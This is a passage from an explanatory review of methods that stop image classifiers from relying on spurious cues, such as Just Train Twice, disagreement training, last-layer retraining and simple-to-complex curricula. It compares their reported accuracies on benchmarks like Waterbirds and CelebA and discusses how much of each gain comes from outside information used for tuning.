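Removing a useful cue also lowers accuracy when the cue still holds. On Colored MNIST, the penalised network was 69.2% accurate when colour was related to the label as in training, compared with 88.6% for standard training. When that relationship was mostly reversed, the penalised network was 68.9% accurate, compared with 16.4% for standard training.

### Repeating the errors of an earlier model

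The competing method, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes, then trains a new network on data that include many copies of each example the first one got wrong. The method relies on the first network learning the spurious feature before anything else, so that its errors are mostly examples where that feature predicts the wrong label.

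If a cue fails on 5% of the examples and the list of examples to repeat contains exactly those, showing each one 19 times per pass makes the cue right only half the time. The cue then carries no information, and examples it has already fitted can't hold back learning of the core feature.

Real error lists are much messier. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of it. The group sizes and rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that a little over half of the list was waterbirds on water, whose background agrees with the label. The first network probably got them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Without these examples, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from correcting class imbalance.

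The gains over standard training were large, from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The method gained much less in Puli and colleagues' later tests. The length of the first stage may account for some of the difference, because the Waterbirds results were good when it lasted 40 to 60 passes and worse when it was shorter or longer. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list is empty. The list is also empty when the cue never fails, which explains the 50% on MNIST-CIFAR.

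### Outside information

When two features agree on every training image, as in the example with crosses and rings, more images of the same kind cannot show which one people want the network to use. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* makes this point about BAR, where the labels would fit place recognition as well as activity recognition.

Tiwari and Shenoy showed that the validation data used to pick the settings determines which feature the sieve suppresses. They trained twice on the same red zeros and green ones, changing only the validation data. When the validation images had random colours, the network learned the digit, and when they had random digits, it learned the colour.

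Such training data doesn't show which features can occur separately or which feature people want the model to use. Unlabelled red rings supply the first piece of information, and a label on a single red ring supplies the second. The table shows where each method gets its information.

| Method | Extra information in training | How the researchers chose the model or its settings | Did that reveal the answer? |
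|---|---|---|---|
| *Evading the Simplicity Bias* | None | Best accuracy on the test set | Yes |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | Unlabelled images from other conditions | Validation accuracy of the two models | It has to, if both features fit the training data |
| Lee and colleagues | Unlabelled images from the test conditions | Usually 16 labelled images from the test conditions | Yes, through those labels |
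| Tiwari and Shenoy | None | Validation images, with or without the cue | Yes in the tests with digits; both ways on BAR |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | The assumption that simple means spurious | Validation images with group labels | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | The assumption that the cue comes first, plus exceptions to it | Validation images with group labels | Yes |

The assumptions in the last two rows are also a kind of outside information, and they can be wrong. If someone wanted a network to read the digits in MNIST-CIFAR, a method that treats simple features as spurious would push it to use the trucks instead.

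The results depend heavily on how the settings are tuned. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, their method dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both lower scores are below standard training, though they had tuned standard training by worst-group accuracy. Lee and colleagues' method dropped less on Waterbirds, from 85.6% to 81.0%, and they found that ordinary labelled data would have been nearly as good for tuning there. On BAR, the sieve scored 72.1% when Tiwari and Shenoy tuned it on a fifth of the test images and 65.8% when they tuned it on images like the training set. The 65.8% is in a way more impressive, because no image in the training or tuning data contradicted the background. The ImageNet weights may have supplied much of the information about people that the network needed.

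These methods can work with little outside information. Liu and colleagues kept 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 group-labelled validation images, though half that number gave 76.0%. But Kirichenko and colleagues got a better result on Waterbirds by using such images to refit the final layer. For a pretrained network whose training data contain exceptions, last-layer retraining seems the better use of the labels. The case for methods that search for new features is stronger when the cue never fails in the training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA without minority examples, Lee and colleagues did better with 4 labelled images than last-layer retraining did with 128, although they also had unlabelled images from the test conditions.

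### Comparing the methods

These methods are hard to rank from their own papers because the baselines differ so much. On the same tumour task, Pagliardini and colleagues report 80.3% for standard training and 93.1% for their disagreement method, a gain of 13 points. Vasudeva and colleagues report 66.5% for standard training and 77.9% for their penalty method, a gain of 11 points.

More recent work mostly supports the view that much of the improvement comes from the outside information, as Hill and colleagues' results on balanced refitting data suggest. Training networks to differ from one another has had mixed results, and Yunis's version worked only for small networks.

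*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares several meanings of "different". It studies networks that keep adjusting to unlabelled images after deployment by changing a few layers to make their predictions more confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In five runs that differed only in the random seed, networks adapting to blurred photographs ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

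Shamsi and colleagues then adapted several copies of the model at once and pushed apart their outputs, weights or input gradients. Adaptation was most stable when they pushed apart the input gradients, the criterion used in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. The method gained 1 to 4 points over earlier adaptation methods, though part of that gain came from averaging several copies. Most of these tests use corrupted photographs without a planted cue that competes with a harder feature, so they provide little evidence on whether input gradients are also the best criterion during training.

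### Simple examples first

Changing the order of the training examples takes less computation than training extra models. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on people as well as networks in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs came in eight kinds, with two versions each of the wing shape, body pattern and antennae. A rule based on one feature, such as the wings, was right for six of the eight kinds.

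Every participant had 240 practice trials, a quarter of them with exceptions. One group got the exceptions evenly mixed in. For a second group, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block to half in the last, and for a third it fell from half to zero. The table shows what people did in a final test without feedback, and the strategies of small networks, each trained on one participant's exact sequence.

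| Order of training | People who learned the rule and the exceptions | People who used the rule alone | Networks that learned both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% |
| Evenly mixed | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% |

Starting with the rule made the bias worse at first. The networks' accuracy on exceptions fell to about 22%, because they applied the rule to everything. Accuracy recovered as exceptions became common. In the last block, half the bugs were exceptions, so the rule was no better than guessing and its errors gave the networks a strong learning signal. Recent practice explains only part of the benefit. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an identical extra block at the end, the advantage on exceptions shrank from about 6 points to 4.

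They argue that the order helps learners recover features they have learned to ignore. A network that settles on the rule early has only weak internal responses to the other features, so the gradients for those features are weak too. This differs from gradient starvation because the network still gets the exceptions wrong.

To test the idea, the researchers first gave 1,027 new people a practice task. After a task that depended on one feature, the simple-to-complex order raised the share who learned the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8%. After a task that combined two features, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%. Networks also benefited more from this order when their practice task had needed only one feature. This difference disappeared when the researchers froze the networks' internal features, as their account predicts. But the frozen networks still gained about 11 points on the exceptions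 from the simple-to-complex order, so recovering ignored features can't be the only reason the order works.

These networks had 32 hidden units and eight possible inputs, and Rubruck and colleagues note that training order has not reliably helped deep networks in general. The method also requires someone to know which examples are exceptions before training starts. For a photograph dataset, the errors of an early-stopped network could provide a rough list, as in *Just Train Twice*, but Rubruck and colleagues did not try this. The method does not apply when the simple cue is always right, because there are no exceptions to save for later.
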